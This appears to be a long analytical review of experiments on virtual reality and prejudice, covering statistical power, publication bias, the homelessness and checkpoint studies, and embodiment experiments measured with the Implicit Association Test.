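| People per group | Effect it detects 80% of the time | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.40 | Average of the significant results |
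|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 14% | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 34% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 81% | 0.45 |

The formula is slightly generous to the smallest groups, since a study with 10 people per group really needs an effect of about 1.3.

The last column shows why small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, even without any cheating. With 30 people per group, the difference between groups must reach 0.51 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.40, only studies that overestimate it by chance reach significance, and their average estimate is 0.68.

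The studies of VR and concern for others had 138 participants on average. Split into two equal groups, that is enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.48. Many studies have three or four groups, so they can reliably detect only larger effects. Detecting the 0.21 advantage that Boomgaarden and colleagues found for immersion would take 356 people per group, and detecting the 0.14 effect on behavior would take 800. A single study of ordinary size therefore can't establish whether a headset is more effective than a screen, and a null result is weak evidence that it isn't.

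### Results that never appear

A meta-analysis averages out the chance errors of single studies only if studies that overestimate the effect and studies that underestimate it are equally likely to be included. Suppose many teams test a scene whose true effect is 0.20, with 30 people per group, and journals publish every significant positive result but only one in five of the others. The published studies will average 0.34. Adding more of them narrows the interval around 0.34 without bringing the estimate closer to 0.20.

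The 2025 collection shows signs of this problem. Canet and Marin-Garcia list nine outcomes they left out because the published data were missing or unusable. In two cases, the original researchers gave no figures because the effect was not significant. In another, they mentioned a measure but never reported a result. Two of the nine were left out because a regression coefficient was too large to convert, so not every omission makes VR look more effective. Canet and Marin-Garcia also excluded 27 theses, conference papers and other publications that were not journal articles, to keep quality consistent. Null results often appear only in theses, so this choice probably raised the average effect. Their method does not correct for missing studies.

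A common check for publication bias is a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones cluster near it. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. This pattern is called a small-study effect, and publication bias is only one possible cause. A small laboratory study may also produce a larger effect because it uses better equipment and watches its participants more closely than a large study can. Canet and Marin-Garcia used funnel plots to find outliers. The average effect is lower in the newer studies (0.36 against 0.44), as one would expect if early results were inflated, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

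Selection can also happen within a study. More than half of the 85 studies measured several types of response. Pimentel and colleagues, who made a film about people displaced by climate change, measured eight outcomes, from empathy to following a relief campaign on social media. With eight independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. The chance is lower if the outcomes are related. Canet and Marin-Garcia guard against this by averaging each study's outcomes into one value for their overall estimate, but averaging cannot correct for disappointing outcomes that researchers leave out of the paper.

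### What participants know, and what is new to them

Participants know whether they are wearing a headset, unlike patients in a blinded drug trial, who don't know whether they are taking the medicine. Someone who answers questions about refugees, watches a film about a refugee child and then answers the same questions again can easily guess what the researchers hope for. Some will give the answers they think the researchers want, which will look like persuasion. Ahn and colleagues used spilled water in their napkin experiments to get around this problem.

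The pooled data offer a partial test of whether politeness explains most of the effect. If it did, measures that are hard to fake should show smaller effects. Effects on behavior, such as donating money, are smaller. But the IAT, which is also harder to fake than a questionnaire, showed an average effect of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for openly stated attitudes. Canet and Marin-Garcia conclude that VR may be especially good at reaching hidden biases. However, with nine studies of one kind and six of the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the IAT results also come from experiments with virtual bodies, so they are weak evidence about films.

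Novelty is harder to assess because it may inflate early results but can also distract people from the message, as Canet and Marin-Garcia point out from several of the studies they reviewed. Hirzle and colleagues advise researchers to let participants practice with the equipment first. That would reduce both effects, but it adds time and raises the cost per participant.

Most of the participants were also students. In the 2025 collection, students aged 18 to 25 showed an average effect of 0.42, and the nine studies of the general public averaged 0.29, which was not significant. Canet and Marin-Garcia infer that these experiences currently work best on young people at university. But the interval for the general public runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both zero and the students' average. There is therefore little evidence that the two groups differ, or that the effect extends beyond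 students.

Inflated early results can also make an effect seem to fade when it hasn't. In the earlier example of studies with 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.40, those with a significant result on the day reported 0.68 on average. If these results led the teams to retest everyone a month later, and the true effect had not faded, only part of the overestimate would remain: the part that came from chance differences between the people assigned to each group. If people's scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.5, the second measurement would average 0.54, and the persistence ratio would be about 80 percent. A team can avoid this by committing to the follow-up before it sees the first result and publishing both results.

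## Do attitudes toward other groups stay changed after virtual perspective-taking?

Researchers who test whether VR reduces prejudice rarely check back later. Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti (2022), in *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, reviewed 64 studies and found only four that took measurements over time. Two projects did follow people for months. One had Californians experience losing their home in VR and surveyed them for two months. The other used VR to show Jewish Israelis a military checkpoint from a Palestinian's point of view and questioned them again five months later. Both teams concluded that the change in attitudes had lasted.

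### Losing a home in virtual reality

Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018), in *Building long-term empathy*, took 130 people from a university and the San Francisco Bay Area through the same 15-minute story about becoming homeless. The main character loses their job, sells most of their belongings and is evicted because they still can't pay the rent. They live in their car until a police officer finds them and the city impounds it. They then ride a bus all night to keep warm, and during the ride one man may come too close and another may steal their backpack.

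Half of the participants read the story and imagined it happening to them. The others went through it in a headset, where they could look around and click on objects. For example, VR users had to find a toothbrush in the car, while readers imagined how hard that would be. Participants answered questions right afterwards and by email two, four and eight weeks later, for a $100 gift card. In total, 117 people completed all four parts, 56 readers and 61 VR users.

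The table shows how far the VR users' average lay above the readers' average, in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | Right after | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes toward homeless people | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Empathy | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Personal distress | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Feeling close to homeless people | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
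| Seeing homeless people as fully human | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The persistence ratio for attitudes is about 150 percent (0.21 / 0.14), but this means very little because the first gap was so small. The gap widened in the first two weeks because the readers' average fell from 6.39 to 5.98 while the VR users' average barely moved (6.56 to 6.54). The VR users then slipped to 6.35 and the readers recovered slightly, which narrowed the gap to 0.21 by week eight. Herrera and colleagues report a significant result for attitudes (p = 0.033), but it concerns how the two groups changed over the eight weeks, not the gap at the end. With groups of this size, every figure in the table has a margin of error of about 0.36, so the final attitude gap could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.57.

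Herrera and colleagues write that VR users felt more empathy at first, and that this difference then dissipated while the better attitudes remained. They point to an older experiment by Batson and colleagues, in which people who took the perspective of convicted murderers had better attitudes than a comparison group a week or two later, but not right after the task. But in Herrera and colleagues' averages, the empathy gap was at least as large after eight weeks as on the first day. Their statistical model found no significant change in the gap over time, which doesn't show that it closed. The later answers are also hard to interpret. The questions asked how softhearted or touched people had felt during the experience, so if the emailed surveys kept that wording, people were partly reporting a memory.

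On a generous interpretation, VR users stayed a little more sympathetic than readers for two months. But the five rows aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same people and several of the measures are correlated.

Nobody measured attitudes toward homeless people before the experience. Even if the medium made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap of 0.21 or more, in one direction or the other, about one time in four. The two groups had scored alike beforehand on a general empathy questionnaire, which makes a large initial difference in attitudes less likely, but an empathetic person can still blame homeless people for being homeless.

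The study also had no untreated group, so it can compare the two ways of delivering the story but can't show how much either one changed attitudes. Both versions may have improved people's attitudes, and the readers' drop in the first two weeks may be that improvement wearing off. Alternatively, neither version may have had any effect, and the scores may simply have drifted.

### What people did about it

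In Study 1, 49 of the 60 VR users in this analysis (82 percent) signed a petition for more affordable housing, compared with 35 of 57 readers (61 percent), even though the petition page reminded them that their taxes would rise. Both groups had just expressed the same level of support for the proposal. But they signed on the day of the experience, so the petition isn't evidence of a lasting effect. Participants could also give up to $10 of their payment to a homeless shelter. VR users offered $6.02 on average and readers $5.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

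The effects were weaker on later measures. After four weeks, participants rated another housing proposal, and VR users supported it slightly more (4.23 versus 4.14 out of 5). Herrera and colleagues call this difference marginally significant (p = 0.08), but a difference this small between groups this small should give a far larger p-value.

Participants also wrote a letter to an elected official after two weeks and one to a friend after eight. The researchers compared the letters on seven features, such as length and the share of anxious words. None differed in the letters to friends. In the letters to officials, one differed significantly, with VR users writing "we," "our" and "us" more often. This might mean that they saw themselves as part of the solution, but one significant result out of 14 comparisons could easily be chance.

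### The same story on a desktop

For Study 2, Herrera and colleagues recruited 452 new people and analyzed the answers of the 439 who finished. More than half of the 439 came from places like museums, schools and senior centers. One group read a packet of facts and statistics about local homelessness. Of the other three groups, one read the story, one used an interactive version on a desktop computer, and one experienced it in the headset.

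| | Facts | Written story | Desktop | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 104 | 113 | 115 |
| Empathy (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 5.31 | 5.21 | 5.16 |
| Closeness to homeless people (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.04 |
| Support for the housing proposal (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.89 | 4.18 |
| Average donation, out of $10 | $7.63 | $7.86 | $8.20 | $8.00 |
| Signed the petition | 75% | 63% | 66% | 85% |

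In Study 2, the story made people feel more empathy than the facts did, but the medium made no detectable difference. VR users scored slightly lower than readers on empathy, which weakens the finding from the smaller Study 1, where they initially scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Most of the Study 2 volunteers had never worn a headset, and Herrera and colleagues suggest that the novelty distracted them. Chance in the smaller study would also explain the difference between the results.

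The petition result held up. The signing rate was 19 percentage points higher in the headset group than in the desktop group, which had the same scenes and choices. This is the best evidence in either study that the headset itself adds something. But the facts packet did nearly as well as the headset, and the ten-point gap between them fell just short of statistical significance. Because the people who read the facts had reported the least empathy, Herrera and colleagues doubt that empathy made people sign. The donations are uninformative because about 70 percent of participants gave the full $10.

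Study 2 left out the attitude scale, and the researchers report no follow-up of its 439 participants, so it can't show whether attitudes last longer after VR. The claim of a two-month effect therefore rests on the 117 people in Study 1. It is also unknown whether people who used the headset would still have been more likely to sign the petition a month later.

### Five months after one minute at a checkpoint

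For *The enemy's gaze* (2019), Hasson, Schori-Eyal and colleagues filmed a one-minute, 360-degree scene in which a Palestinian man and an apparently pregnant woman approach two Israeli soldiers at a roadblock. An argument breaks out, the man reaches into his jacket, and the scene ends when the soldiers raise their rifles. The team filmed it twice, once from the couple's position and once from the soldiers'.

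In a first experiment, 112 Jewish Israeli students watched one of the two versions in a headset. Some of those with the soldiers' view were also told to imagine being one of the Palestinians. Students who saw the scene as the couple and students who imagined it both felt more empathy (4.76 and 4.93 out of 7) than students who simply watched as the soldiers (3.84). Hasson and colleagues found no significant difference on any measure when they compared seeing with imagining directly. They still conclude that seeing through Palestinian eyes works better, because only the seeing group differed significantly from the soldiers' view on several measures other than empathy.

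The second experiment dropped the imagining group and added a follow-up. One hundred students watched the scene, half from the Palestinian view and half from the soldiers' view. Five months later the researchers invited them to what looked like an unrelated study, and 55 took part, 26 from the Palestinian-view group and 29 from the soldiers'-view group. They answered questions about Palestinians in general and decided whether to shoot a possible attacker in eight written scenarios. They also judged a real case then in the news, in which an Israeli soldier had killed a Palestinian attacker who was already incapacitated.

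The gaps below again come from the published averages. Positive numbers mean students who had stood with the couple were more favorable to Palestinians or judged the soldier more harshly.

| Measure | Same day (100 people) | Five months later (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Palestinians as fully human | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Not seeing them as a threat | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Caution about shooting | not measured | 0.58 |
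| Guilt and shame over the real killing | not measured | 0.61 |
| Judging the killing immoral | not measured | 0.51 |
| Favoring a harsher punishment | not measured | 0.51 |

Hasson and colleagues report larger effects, from 0.58 to 0.81, but 0.4 to 0.6 is the better range for comparison with other studies. They adjusted for gender, age and political ideology, which is reasonable, and then measured the gap against the variation that remained. That variation is smaller than the ordinary spread between people, so the same gap looks bigger. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.53.

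On a dehumanization scale from 0 to 100, the averages behind the first row rose from 33 on the first day to 41 after five months in the soldiers'-view group, and from 22 to 31 in the Palestinian-view group. The gap between the groups remained, but both averages got worse, and the Palestinian-view group ended up about where the soldiers'-view group had begun. Either views of Palestinians hardened over those months or the students who came back had been more hostile from the start. We can't tell which from the published averages, because the first-day figures include all 100 students, not just the 55 who returned.

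### What a 45 percent dropout allows one to conclude

Hasson and colleagues found that gender, age, ideology and the version of the scene didn't predict who came back. Together, these factors explained less than 1.5 percent of the variation in dropout, so the researchers infer that it was mostly random. They don't report whether students' answers on the first day predicted their return, which would be a more telling check. A student who resented being put in the Palestinians' place may have been less willing to sign up for another study. If so, the Palestinian-view group would look more sympathetic at five months than it was.

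If the typical gap was 0.5 among the 55 students who returned and zero among the 45 who didn't, the average for everyone would be about 0.28. To bring that average down to zero, the missing students would need a gap of about 0.6 in the other direction, meaning that the Palestinian view had made them considerably more hostile. Dropout could therefore easily halve the effect but would be unlikely to erase it. The invitation also makes bias less likely, because students who didn't know the two studies were connected had less reason to avoid the second one or to give answers that would please the researchers.

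The small sample is a bigger worry. With groups of 26 and 29 people, a true effect of 0.2 would reach significance only about one time in nine, and the estimate would then be more than twice the true effect. The six outcomes come from the same 55 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Everyone saw the scene from one side or the other, so the gap may partly exist because the soldiers' view hardened some students' attitudes. Hasson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the soldiers' position is the natural one for Jewish Israelis, most of whom serve in the army or have friends and relatives who did. That is plausible, but a group that watched nothing would have shown whether the soldiers' view had a hardening effect.

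The experiment also doesn't test the effect of the headset, since both groups wore one. A related study by Hasler and colleagues, included in Tassinari and colleagues' 2022 review, showed 100 Jewish Israeli men a checkpoint conflict as either a 360-degree or a flat video. The 360-degree viewers judged the soldiers' actions as less moral and less justified than the flat-video viewers did. This shows that the medium affected opinions about one incident, but the effect may not last beyond the day.

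The same review describes a test by Lai and colleagues of nine brief interventions against automatic racial preferences, as measured by the IAT. All nine worked immediately, but none still worked after a delay of several hours to several days. Beelmann and Heinemann's meta-analysis covered 81 structured programs for children and teenagers. Only ten evaluations measured long-term effects, but those found stable or growing benefits. The one-minute checkpoint film is much more like one of Lai's interventions than like a school program, so I would not have expected its effect to last five months. Hasson's students did answer open questions, and their answers may behave differently from reaction times, but I would want to see the result repeated with several hundred people before relying on it.

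### Meeting the other group instead

In virtual contact, users keep their own point of view and meet a member of the other group. The idea comes from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially if their members meet as equals, cooperate toward a common goal and have the support of the authorities. VR can easily provide these conditions, which are hard to arrange in a divided town.

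The 2022 review by Tassinari and colleagues covered 64 studies. In 28, participants met members of another group as themselves, and in 36 they took the other group's point of view. Results were mixed for both approaches, with prejudice falling in some studies, rising in others and sometimes not changing. In over 80 percent of the studies, the reviewers judged that there was a high or unclear risk that participants' awareness of the purpose or the condition had influenced the results. Only one of the 64 let real members of different groups meet through avatars. In most of the others, a computer program, an actor in a film or a member of the research team represented the other group.

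One trial in the review directly tested whether the effects last. Yuen and Mak had 206 people in Hong Kong either experience life in VR as someone with anxiety and depression, read a text from that person's perspective, or do neither. Both the VR group and the readers showed less stigma than the untreated group, right afterwards and at a later follow-up, and VR did no better than the text. If that result is typical, the lasting change comes from the content and doesn't require VR.

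Félix (2023), in *Preconceito, Teoria de Contacto e Embodiment na ótica de uma metanálise*, a Portuguese master's thesis, pooled 64 studies (6,577 participants) of contact through digital platforms, from video calls and social networks to headsets. Digital contact reduced prejudice by r = 0.13, or a d of about 0.26. VR reduced it by 0.06 more than the other platforms on the r scale (p = 0.51). Based on the standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from a useful advantage of 0.23 for VR to a small disadvantage of 0.12. The comparison was also not matched, because different platforms appeared in different studies, with different groups and measures.

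Newer experiments have made the contact more realistic. In *The effects of positive and negative intergroup contact in virtual reality*, Tassinari, Aulbach and colleagues (2024) had participants play a VR ball game with a teammate who was controlled by a person and had either a Black or a white avatar. In Finland, the pandemic limited the sample to 53 people, about a third of the number planned. Feelings toward Black people rose from 69 to 78 on a 100-point scale among those with a Black teammate and stayed at 74 among the rest. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, since the group with a Black teammate started lower. There was no effect on the Implicit Association Test.

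In Italy, with 134 people, the effect appeared on the IAT instead. Those who had cooperated with a Black avatar showed less bias on it than those who had cooperated with a white one, but openly stated attitudes didn't differ. Because the two experiments found effects on different measures, they support virtual contact less strongly than if they had agreed. The researchers also excluded nine people in Finland and 17 in Italy who couldn't say what skin color the other avatar had, which suggests that contact in a game can be too brief for people to notice the other person's group. Neither experiment followed participants beyond the day of the game.

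*Intergroup contact in virtual reality* (2026) tested 262 participants in the United States, varying whether they wore their own face or a stranger's, whether the virtual person they met was of their own race, and whether the meeting was pleasant. According to the researchers' own summary, the VICTR Lab's *Intergroup contact in VR Publication*, wearing a stranger's face made people more accepting of virtual people from the other group, and pleasant contact increased their sense of overlap with others. The summary gives no results from a later date.

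### Is virtual reality an "empathy machine"?

The filmmaker Chris Milk called VR the "ultimate empathy machine" in a 2015 talk, and Facebook, HTC and the United Nations later put millions of dollars into VR projects for social causes. The objection is that a headset can reproduce what a person in trouble sees, but not what it is like to be in trouble. Herrera and colleagues concede that 15 minutes of virtual homelessness could not simulate hunger or desperation. Users also know that the experience will end soon.

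A user who mistakes the simulation for the real experience may come away with a worse understanding than before. Herrera's team cites an experiment in which wearing blindfolds to simulate blindness made sighted people more concerned for blind people but also spread misinformation and reinforced stereotypes. In the 2022 review, an augmented reality simulation of schizophrenia made people want more distance from patients unless they were also told to empathize. A film of a man talking about his life with schizophrenia led to more stigma when watched in a headset than on a flat screen. Tassinari and colleagues warn that increased empathy can make people more helpful and more paternalistic without making them more willing to oppose inequality.

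Defenders of VR can answer that ordinary imagination has the same flaws and fewer safeguards. People who imagine being homeless fill the gaps with their own stereotypes, whereas a scene based on interviews with homeless people, as Herrera's was, gives everyone the same details. On this view, the failures come from poor design. Tassinari and colleagues suspect that unpleasant experiences in another person's position make people withdraw from the group. That would be a problem for designers, because an honest portrayal of discrimination is unpleasant. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the checkpoint scene ended with rifles pointing at the viewer and still made students more sympathetic.

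I think the defenders make the stronger case about imagination and the critics about the slogan. Canet and Marin-Garcia's pooled results show a gain in emotional empathy on the same day, but in Study 2 the written story produced as much empathy as the headset. The headset's advantage was in signatures, which empathy doesn't seem to explain, and the packet of facts led to almost as many.

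## Does inhabiting a different virtual body have lasting effects?

In the homelessness and checkpoint studies, participants entered another person's situation. Other experiments mostly change only the participant's body. People look down or into a virtual mirror, see a body that is taller, older or a different skin color, and then take a test of how they act or think. Dozens of experiments have measured the effect during the session or right after it, but very few have measured it later.

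### How strong is the Proteus effect?

Yee and Bailenson named the Proteus effect in 2007, partly because of an experiment in which people with taller avatars bargained harder over money. Ratan and colleagues, who later pooled 46 experiments on the effect, report that result as r = 0.33 with 48 participants, which corresponds to a d of about 0.70. If the participants had formed two equal groups, the confidence interval for d would run from about 0.13 to 1.27. Ratan and colleagues also report that the influence of height carried over to the face-to-face meetings that followed.

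Across all 46 experiments, with 3,867 participants, the average effect was r = 0.24, and subsets averaged between 0.22 and 0.26. Bailenson and colleagues give matching averages without naming the measure, so theirs are also correlations, equivalent to a d of about 0.45 to 0.54.

That average is probably too high because of the small-study effect. Of the 46 studies, the seven with fewer than 35 participants had an average r of 0.47, compared with 0.16 for the seven with 140 or more. Ratan and colleagues asked 28 researchers for unpublished work and got four more papers. A standard correction for missing studies lowered their average to 0.18, or a d of about 0.37.

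Ratan and colleagues call the effect reliable and the unexplained variation between studies low, but sampling chance accounts for only 0.010 of the 0.019 variance between results. The remaining 0.009 implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.09 on the r scale, so most would lie between about 0.05 and 0.43, and some avatars may have almost no effect. In their table, the nine studies that mostly tested factors such as controlling or customizing an avatar have the lowest average effect, 0.22. Ratan and colleagues mistakenly describe that average as the highest, and on that basis suggest that the effect grows when people control or customize their avatar.

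*A new meta-analysis of the Proteus effect*, by Beyea, Ratan and colleagues, increased the number of experiments to 56. The average effect barely changed (r = 0.23, or d = 0.47), and it was stronger in VR than on flat screens. This is some evidence that the headset strengthens the effect, but VR experiments need expensive equipment and tend to be small, so the same bias that inflates results in small studies may explain part of the difference.

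Neither average shows how long the effect lasts. Ratan and colleagues had hoped to compare people's behavior during and after avatar use, but only five of the 46 studies had measured it afterwards, too few for a comparison. They suppose that the link between an avatar's traits and the user's view of themselves "likely decays slowly," but have no data to support this.

At least one of the 46 experiments tested for an effect a week later. It is part of a series on racial bias, a good place to look for a lasting effect because several teams have tested the central finding.

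### Wearing a Black body

The main measure in this series is the IAT. *What We Can (and Can't) Infer About Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments* (Byrd, 2019) describes the race version. People press keys to sort words into good and bad and faces into Black and white, first separately and then together. In one combined round, white faces share a key with good words, and in another, Black faces do. Someone who is faster and more accurate when white faces share a key with good words gets a positive score. Scores run from −2 to 2, and researchers usually call a score above 0.15 a slight bias, above 0.35 moderate and above 0.65 strong.

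Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, describe a 2013 study in which Peck and colleagues gave the IAT to 60 white women about three days before a virtual reality session and again right after. Participants spent about 12 minutes in an empty virtual room with a mirror while 12 virtual people, half Black and half white, walked past. They were split into four groups of 15. One group had a Black body, one a white body and one a purple body. The fourth had no body but saw a Black figure in the mirror that did not move in step with them.

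Average bias fell only in the group with the Black body. The purple-body group helps to rule out the possibility that any unfamiliar body would reduce bias, and the fourth group suggests that merely looking at a Black figure isn't enough. Ratan and colleagues reported an effect of r = 0.39 based on 30 people, which corresponds to d = 0.85. With 15 people per group, the confidence interval for d runs from 0.13 to 1.56. Other researchers used the rubber hand illusion instead of VR and reported a similar drop among White participants who felt that a Black rubber hand was their own. In this illusion, people see a fake hand touched while they feel the same touch on their real hand.

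### One week later

Banakou and colleagues (2016) tested whether the drop lasts. They gave 60 white women at the University of Barcelona either a Black or a white virtual body. The women warmed up in front of a mirror for five minutes, then followed a virtual Tai Chi teacher for ten. They did this once, twice or three times, with two days between sessions, so each combination of body and number of sessions had only ten people. Everyone took the IAT one week before the first session and one week after the last.

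The average score before the experiment was 0.59. A week after the last session, it was 0.60 among the 30 women who had worn the white body and 0.36 among the 29 who had worn the Black one, after the researchers excluded one outlier from the second group. Calculated from the published standard errors, the difference between the groups is a d of about 0.78, with an interval from 0.27 to 1.29. By the usual labels, the women who had worn the Black body still had a moderate bias on average.

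This result doesn't show how much of the effect lasted the week, because nobody took the IAT right after the session. Dividing the 0.78 by Peck's 0.85 wouldn't establish that nearly all of it did, because the two figures come from different people and different scenes, and each could easily be off by half a standard deviation or more.

There was also no group that stayed out of VR. In Peck's experiment, and among the Barcelona women who had only one session, average bias rose in participants who wore the white body. Some of the gap between groups after a single session may therefore come from increased bias in the comparison group.

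Repeated sessions didn't clearly strengthen the effect of the Black body. Banakou and colleagues found no significant difference by number of sessions (p = 0.17) and no sign that extra sessions reduced bias more in one body than in the other. With ten people per cell, though, they could have detected only a very large difference. They then tested 30 more women, all in the white body, with a European teacher, to check whether pleasant contact with the original Asian teacher had reduced bias in general. The change of teacher made no significant difference.

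Across all participants, bias fell with more sessions, whichever body the women had worn (p = 0.036). Practice at the IAT can't explain this, because everyone took it twice. But women with three sessions came to the laboratory five times, compared with three times for women with one session. The extra visits gave them more time to get used to the equipment and more chances to guess the purpose of the Tai Chi sessions, since the study had begun with a test about race.

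### When the scene turns hostile

Groom and colleagues had found the opposite years earlier. White people who did a virtual job interview in a Black body showed more implicit bias afterward than those who did it in a white body. One explanation is that a job interview brings up racial stereotypes, while an empty room and a Tai Chi lesson do not.

Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020) tested this with 92 white women in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*. Each woman stood for three minutes at a virtual crossroads, in a Black or white body, while about 80 white pedestrians walked around her. The pedestrians either smiled and nodded, ignored her, or frowned, stared and changed direction to avoid her. The researchers compared groups of about 15 women on their IAT scores right after the scene, adjusted for their scores about a week before.

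Women in the Black body scored 0.23 lower than women in the white body when the crowd was friendly and 0.20 lower when it was neutral. When it was hostile, the two groups scored about the same, with the Black-body group 0.07 higher. The abstract describes implicit bias as higher for those in a Black body when the scene is negative, but this holds only in comparison with the Black-body groups in the friendlier scenes. The hostile crowd seems to have removed the reduction in bias, and it would take a much larger experiment to show whether it can make people more biased than they would otherwise be.

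The benefit disappeared in the scene where a white user experiences discrimination, which is the obvious one to build for anyone who hopes to use embodiment against racism. A lasting effect is also harder to predict because the result depends on how other characters behave for a few minutes.

The experiment also tested an explanation that Banakou and colleagues proposed in 2016. They suggested that wearing a Black body links the idea "Black" to the self, and that because most people think well of themselves, some of the good feeling carries over. If so, people with higher self-esteem should show a larger drop in bias. The 2020 team measured self-esteem beforehand and found that it contributed nothing to the results. They attribute this to a lack of variation between participants, which is possible, but the idea remains unsupported.

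### Attempts by other teams

Slater is a coauthor of both Barcelona studies and of Peck's. Results from other groups are weaker.

Thériault, Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Body Swapping with a Black Person Boosts Empathy*, registered their plans before collecting data, which keeps researchers from choosing the analysis that looks best. They divided 90 people into three groups. One group used headsets to swap live views with a Black member of the research team, another imagined a day in that person's life, and the third imagined a day in their own. The people who swapped views scored higher than the third group on parts of an empathy measure, but neither swapping views nor imagining the other person's day changed explicit or implicit racial bias. With about 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.72 or more, so it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Swapping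 views with a real person is also different from moving a virtual body as one's own.

*Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (Pyasik, Proverbio and Pia, 2023) reports that wearing a Black avatar reduced white participants' racial bias. About 16 participants wore a Black avatar and about 16 a white one, with no other characters in the scene, and bias fell significantly only in the first group. But that group had started higher, at 0.62 against 0.45, and the two groups ended nearly equal, at 0.42 and 0.38. People who score unusually high on a noisy test tend to score lower the next time, so much of the fall may be regression to the mean.

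Pyasik and colleagues also recorded brain responses to sentences that contradicted ethnic stereotypes. Such sentences normally produce a stronger N400, a brain wave that grows when a word clashes with what a person expects. The increase was equal in both groups, so there was no sign that the Black avatar had weakened the stereotypes. The researchers suggest that embodiment changes how people feel about a group but not what they have learned to expect of it. This is only one possible explanation, because they had no N400 reading from before the experience and some of the sentences were about other ethnic groups.

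*What my bias meant for my embodiment* (2024) moved Peck's design to ordinary computers. From home, 158 University of Florida students, 54 percent of them white, toured a virtual campus building with a Black, white or alien avatar or with none. The average IAT score fell slightly in all four conditions, and the avatar made no difference. The researchers attribute the fall to practice, as the students took the test twice in a short time. They conclude that changing bias takes a stronger feeling of embodiment. That may be right, but the study had no headset group, so it can't show that a headset would have worked.

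The table collects the average IAT scores from the studies that report them before and after.

| Study and group | Before | After | When the second test took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banakou and colleagues, 2016: Black body | 0.59* | 0.36 | One week later |
| Banakou and colleagues, 2016: white body | 0.59* | 0.60 | One week later |
| Banakou and colleagues, 2020: all six groups | 0.50 | 0.39 | Same visit |
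| Pyasik and colleagues: Black avatar | 0.62 | 0.42 | Same visit |
| Pyasik and colleagues: white avatar | 0.45 | 0.38 | Same visit |
| *What my bias meant for my embodiment*: all four groups | 0.56 | 0.49 | Same day |

*Average of both groups together.

In the Florida study, scores fell by 0.07 regardless of the avatar, and in Pyasik's study they fell by the same amount with a white avatar. A drop from before to after is therefore weak evidence that having a Black avatar had an effect. The relevant comparison is between groups, and the difference is clearest in the 2016 experiment.

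Higgins, Alcock and colleagues (2024), in *Perspective matters*, reviewed 12 studies that used VR embodiment to investigate racial attitudes. They call the findings contradictory and suspect that differences in method, including inconsistent equipment and measures, explain why. They pooled IAT results in two small meta-analyses, one of four studies and one of five. Even if five studies with 20 people per group all measured the same effect, the pooled estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, so pooling at this scale can't show whether the average effect is moderate or close to zero.

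### Other brief interventions faded within days

Banakou and colleagues compare their one-week result with the nine brief interventions that Lai and colleagues followed up in 2016, all of which stopped working within days. Lai's team had earlier tested 17 interventions. The most successful gave people examples that contradicted the stereotype, while perspective-taking and appeals to equality were among the least effective.

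Banakou and colleagues argue that embodiment differs from Lai's perspective-taking exercise, in which people looked at a picture of a Black person and had to imagine that person's experiences. People in a virtual body don't have to imagine anything, since they see a Black body move as they move. This distinction is fair and would explain why embodiment could work where imagination failed, but it doesn't explain why the effect would last a week after people leave the virtual body.

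Banakou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 with groups of 29 and 30. By a rough calculation, that result is about 40 times as likely if the true effect is 0.5 as it is if there is no effect. If one brief intervention in ten reduces implicit bias for a week, the result raises the chance that embodiment is one of them to about 82 percent. If only one in fifty does, it raises the chance to about 45 percent. The nine failures that Lai reports make the one-in-fifty figure more reasonable. The calculation assumes that the researchers would have analyzed the data the same way and published the result whatever they found, but the paper mentions no registered plan.

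### Does a lower IAT score change how people act?

Suppose that the drop is real and lasts. Its importance then depends on what an IAT score has to do with conduct.

Banakou and colleagues defend the IAT by pointing to research in which its scores predicted behavior between people of different races, such as eye contact, physical distance and hiring decisions, better than openly stated attitudes did. People may also be unaware of their own bias, in which case a questionnaire can't reveal it.

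In the 2020 experiment, the women took the IAT twice, about a week apart, and their two scores correlated at only about 0.4, judging from the published slope and standard deviations. Their two scores on a questionnaire about attitudes toward Black people correlated at 0.86. A person's IAT score is therefore a poor guide to their score a week later, and it can't be a good guide to what they will do. Averages over large groups are more stable, but the groups in these experiments are small.

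An IAT score can also predict behavior without causing it. People who grew up with certain messages about race may have both higher scores and colder manners, and lowering their scores for a week would then leave their manners unchanged. Even if the score did cause the behavior, the effect on behavior would be smaller than the effect on the score. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two, for example, an IAT drop of 0.78 standard deviations would shift behavior by about 0.16 standard deviations, and an experiment would need more than 600 people per group to detect that reliably.

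The score may also reflect what stands out to people rather than their attitudes. Rothermund and Wentura proposed that people tend to pair whatever stands out among the faces with whatever stands out among the words, whether or not they associate the two in everyday life. If so, seeing a Black body in the mirror for ten minutes might lower the score by making Black faces stand out less, without changing how people feel about Black people.

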